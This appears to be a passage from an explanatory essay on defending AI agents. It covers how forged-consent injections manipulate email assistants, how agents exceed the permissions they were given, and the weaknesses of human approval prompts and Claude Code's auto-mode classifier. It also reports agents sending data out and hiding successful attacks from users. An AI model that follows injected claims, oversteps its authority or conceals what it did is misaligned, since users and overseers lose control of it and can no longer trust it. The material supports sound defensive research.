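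| Assistant's model | Original emails | Emails revised against Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user appeared to authorise such replies. When a sender simply claimed to have permission, Sonnet 4.6 usually recognised this as the sender's claim, but in one published example it treated the invented message as something the user had "explicitly stated". This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

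The experiment shows that the assistant believed false claims too readily, but it does not show that the assistant had no way to reject them. A search of the user's sent mail could have shown that the earlier message did not exist. A rule that only the user's own request can authorise a reply would have blocked all 145 attacks, but it would also make the assistant ignore real standing arrangements that it learned about from an email. The experiment included no such arrangements, so it does not show how much legitimate work the rule would prevent.

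The conditions also favoured the attacker. The attacker could read the assistant's instructions, which said to send an email without asking the user whenever sending was appropriate. A successful attack produced only a routine reply, which is much less harmful than a payment, and models may be harder to manipulate when more is at stake.

The researchers also told the attacker to use only persuasion, such as describing the harm of a late answer, and not to invent consent. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes invented consent anyway, so the researchers do not consider this figure reliable.

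### Unclear permission without an attacker

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 scenarios, a user casually gave an assistant permission to handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something the permission didn't cover. The researchers compared assistants that received the uncovered request immediately with assistants that had first handled between one and ten permitted requests.

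| Model | Carried out the other request, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The assistants still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests with or without the history, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. Earlier examples apparently helped them infer what the user meant. But an attacker who can influence those examples might also be able to get the assistant to treat more actions as permitted.

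Some of the boundaries in this test are debatable. In one case, the user says the assistant may "make or update tasks" for a colleague. The researchers count changing a task's priority as a violation, though many users would consider that an update.

Another test used 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once. One was to do an internal task the assistant was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker. The other was to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

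These failures differ from the one in the theorem because the assistant already had the information it needed, or the user could supply it in one sentence. The owner of the firm could therefore prevent many mistakes by stating what the assistant must not do, as well as what it may do.

### Can a model separate instructions from data?

A related line of research examines whether models can reliably treat some text as instructions and the rest as material to work on. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, define a separation score for this. Let *s* be the task, *d* the data and *x* an extra instruction, called a probe. If *g*(*s*, *d*) is the model's distribution of outputs for a task and its data, the score is

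sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

D measures how different two distributions are, and E averages over many examples. A model that ignores the boundary gives the same output wherever the probe is, so it scores zero.

The researchers estimate the score by checking the model's output for a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. To calculate the estimate, the researchers take the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and find the share that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

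With ordinary prompts, nine models of the time scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered 50.0% of the probes they should have answered, down from 67.8%. GPT-4 did well on both measures with a better prompt, though it had helped generate the test. The researchers note that experiments like theirs cannot prove separation impossible. The models are also now old.

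Changing the model's architecture can improve separation without that loss. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data, so the same word is represented differently in data than in instructions. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, mostly with little change in answer quality. On one set of injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, even though the models had not been trained on attacks. The tests covered only single exchanges, not agents working over many steps.

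Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect separation is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. Part of their case concerns how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

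*P* = ½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. A TV of 0.9 would give an error rate of 5%. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the distributions overlap to some extent deep inside the model. They exempt systems with separate encoders, strict limits on which text can influence other text, or a permission policy outside the model.

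*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another limited impossibility result, for programs that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. If such a program leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every prompt safe. The result does not cover systems that can reject prompts.

None of these results settles the case of the supplier's email. Even if the assistant perfectly separated instructions from data, and knew the whole email was data from the supplier's account, it would not know whether the owner had approved the payment. Better separation helps against emails that give the assistant orders, but it does not verify the facts the assistant needs for its task.

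### Does this mean an agent can have only two of three properties?

When the assistant cannot verify a claim, the theorem implies a choice much like Raghavan and Schneier's trilemma. Refusing to act protects the firm but leaves genuine work undone, which makes the assistant less capable. Acting on the claim completes the work but makes the assistant easier to manipulate. Asking the owner could preserve both capability and robustness, but would make the assistant less autonomous.

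This supports a narrow version of the idea that an agent can have only two of the three. The error rates add up to 1 only when the evidence is identical. Suppose 2% of the firm's supplier emails depend on claims that no record can confirm. If the assistant set those aside, unverifiable claims would not stop it from handling the other 98% unattended.

The size of that exception depends on the firm's records as well as the model. When the owner starts logging approvals, the assistant can safely complete more payments without asking more questions. All three properties can therefore improve together, which a strict trilemma would rule out. An assistant told to "sort out whatever is in my inbox" will meet more claims that nobody recorded beforehand, so the trade-off is harder to avoid for that kind of work.

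## Can human approval protect an agent without ending its autonomy?

When the firm's email assistant cannot tell whether the owner approved a payment, it can ask. Most of the views, including Meta's Rule of Two, rely on a person at some point. Asking protects the firm only if the owner recognizes the bad requests, and the assistant loses its autonomy if it has to ask often.

### Forms of oversight

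In the simplest arrangement, the agent asks for human approval before each action that could change something. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Code began this way. It could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network.

A person can instead approve a plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, as Anthropic explains, the agent sets out its intended steps, and the user can edit them before anything happens. The user judges the overall strategy, but before the agent has read the emails or web pages that might mislead it.

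Other products ask for approval only before consequential actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk tasks. Developers can use fewer of these prompts if they make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests checkpoints that let users undo an agent's work.

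A person can also watch an agent work and interrupt it. Operator has a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email, where it works only under active supervision. As Claude Code users gain experience, they shift from approving each step towards interrupting. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, since users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt. However, supervision seems to decrease as work gets harder. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

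Agents can also decide when to ask a human. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when a request is unclear, but an agent that has accepted a false claim may see no reason to ask.

### An agent that takes 200 actions a day

All the numbers in this example are invented. The owner's assistant takes 200 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible payments or emails. The rest are searches, drafts and filing. Over 250 working days, attackers manipulate the assistant into attempting 100 forged payments or emails. The owner approves 95% of forgeries without checking and refuses the other 5%.

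| Form of oversight | Prompts per day | Forged actions that pass, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 | 95 |
| Approve a plan for each of three tasks | 3 | 100 |
| Approve the same plans, with code blocking any departure | 3 | 40 |
| Approve only irreversible actions | 20 | 95 |
| Watch and interrupt | 0 | At least 95 |

With plan approval, the attacks arrive after the owner has agreed to the plan, so the owner never sees the forged actions. Code that holds the assistant to its plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does, would block any forged actions that do not fit it. The table assumes that 60 do not fit and that the other 40 use planned steps, such as a payment with a thief's account number. The last row assumes that an owner who watches also overlooks 95% of forgeries. Some payments may finish before the owner can stop them.

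Cutting the prompts from 200 to 20 a day makes careful checking practical, but it stops no extra forgeries if the owner keeps approving 95% of them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested several approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, and people using the most helpful one took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, 200 prompts would take the owner about 1 hour 50 minutes a day, and 20 would take 11 minutes. Forgeries would also make up 1 in 50 prompts instead of 1 in 500, which gives the owner more reason to check each one.

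### How carefully people check

Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may just prefer another approach.

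A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5% refused it after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts.

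The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing people with a product meant to replace their approvals. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a forged invoice.

Many users turn approval prompts off. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically.

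A sandbox can reduce permission prompts while keeping some limits on the agent. Anthropic let Claude Code write freely inside the user's project folder and blocked network access by default, which cut permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would take the owner from 200 prompts a day to 32. It would probably not remove the prompts about payments, because payments require access outside the sandbox.

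Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on automatic review by a model, and a third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action.

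The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. However, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic review did. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved most of the agent's requests. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compared whole designs, so it is unclear from the experiment which feature caused the difference. The agent also overreached without any attacker prompting it.

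### Auto mode

Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is to have a model make most of these decisions. Auto mode, which also supplied the safeguards in the July 2026 browser tests, handles a proposed action in Claude Code as follows:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting a website, go to a classifier. This is a separate Claude model, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
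3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned, so a hostile web page cannot address it directly and a manipulated agent cannot argue with it. Anthropic reported these error rates when it introduced the design:

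| Error | Actions tested | Quick answer only | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 from employees' real work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an action that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an attempt to send out private data | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning makes auto mode practical, because users would not tolerate having 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, but it also blocks fewer dangerous actions. At 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would have about one harmless action blocked daily. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

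In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In a separate exercise, the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

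Figures from real use are less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a stress test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which the classifier does not check. The scenarios were chosen for their ambiguity, so the result is weak evidence of the average miss rate, but ordinary requests are often ambiguous too.

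The forged supplier invoice would be difficult for auto mode to catch. The classifier would receive the owner's request to pay the invoices that are due and a proposed payment of £840 to an account, but not the email. It therefore could not detect that the account number came from the email instead of the firm's records. Anthropic accepts this loss of information about where values come from in order to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

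Auto mode is replacing approval prompts as the default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

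### What the person approving cannot see

Even an attentive person may lack the information to judge a request. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the default permission prompts in some products, including the agent Manus, give no context.

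The harmful step can also come before the one the user is asked to approve. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary. The approval prompt doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

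People who supervise an agent by reading its final answer have a similar problem. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often a successful injection leaves no sign in that answer. They attacked four models on AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the attacker's action, and they checked a sample of its judgements against people's. The table gives their results for an attack designed to stay hidden, with no defences in place.

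| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded and stayed hidden | Share of successes that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

When AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded on the same models, the agents left the attacker's action out of their answers 50% to 83% of the time, even though the attack isn't designed to hide it. The new attack produced more hidden successes mainly because it succeeded more often.

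Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with five defences. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, lowered the new attack's success rate to between 4.0% and 20.2%, depending on the model. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 74% to 96% stayed hidden. A firm that used such a defence would suffer fewer successful attacks, but its staff could not rely on the agent's answers to reveal the others.

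The study did not include users making decisions, and its models are weaker than the best current ones. It considered only the final answer, so a person who read the full record of tool calls might still notice the attack. Most scenarios in the 2026 public competition also required concealment.

Sometimes the attacker deceives the user first. In a test inside Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, among routine steps, to send login credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had entered the instruction, so a check that compared the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on the files the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

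### Rare prompts that show the evidence

Supporters of approval can reply that most of these failures involve too many prompts with too little information. They would ask for approval only before actions that could cause irreversible harm, and would show the person what the action will do and where its data came from. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of showing such information with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

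| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the log linked to a statement of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

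In the auditor example, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data and would send it to the auditor, and the user had to decide whether that was acceptable. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

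Hossain and colleagues cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also made them more confident when they were wrong. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the action a person approves can differ from the one the agent carries out, so the software should ask again if any detail changes after approval.

The screen can show only what the software behind it detects, which was 89.2% of violations in separate tests. When the software blocked actions automatically instead of informing a person, it reduced the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is not directly comparable with the volunteers' results, but it suggests that some of the evidence collected for a person would be more useful to a program that can block the action.

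Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. An owner who sees one forgery in 50 prompts, or one in 500, may be less alert. The main evidence for keeping prompts rare is that the testers refused less as sessions went on, and Yan's results give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts are enough. Supporters of approval recommend showing people only a few well-documented prompts a day, but none of these experiments followed people under those conditions for months.

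For many agents, prompts could be that rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. The owner's assistant takes 20 a day because its job is to pay invoices and send emails. If permission rules let it pay accounts on file and send routine replies to known suppliers, perhaps two decisions a day would be left.

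One of those prompts might read: "Pay £840 to a new account. The account number comes from an email received today. Your records show a different account for this supplier." The owner could then call the supplier on a known number to check whether the new account is genuine, which neither the assistant nor a classifier could tell from the email. If all 100 forgeries in the earlier example led to prompts like this, and the owner approved unsafe ones at the same rate as users of the best screen in the study, about 24 would get through instead of 95. The assistant would still take 99% of its actions unattended. The firm would still need payment limits for forged invoices that use accounts already on file.
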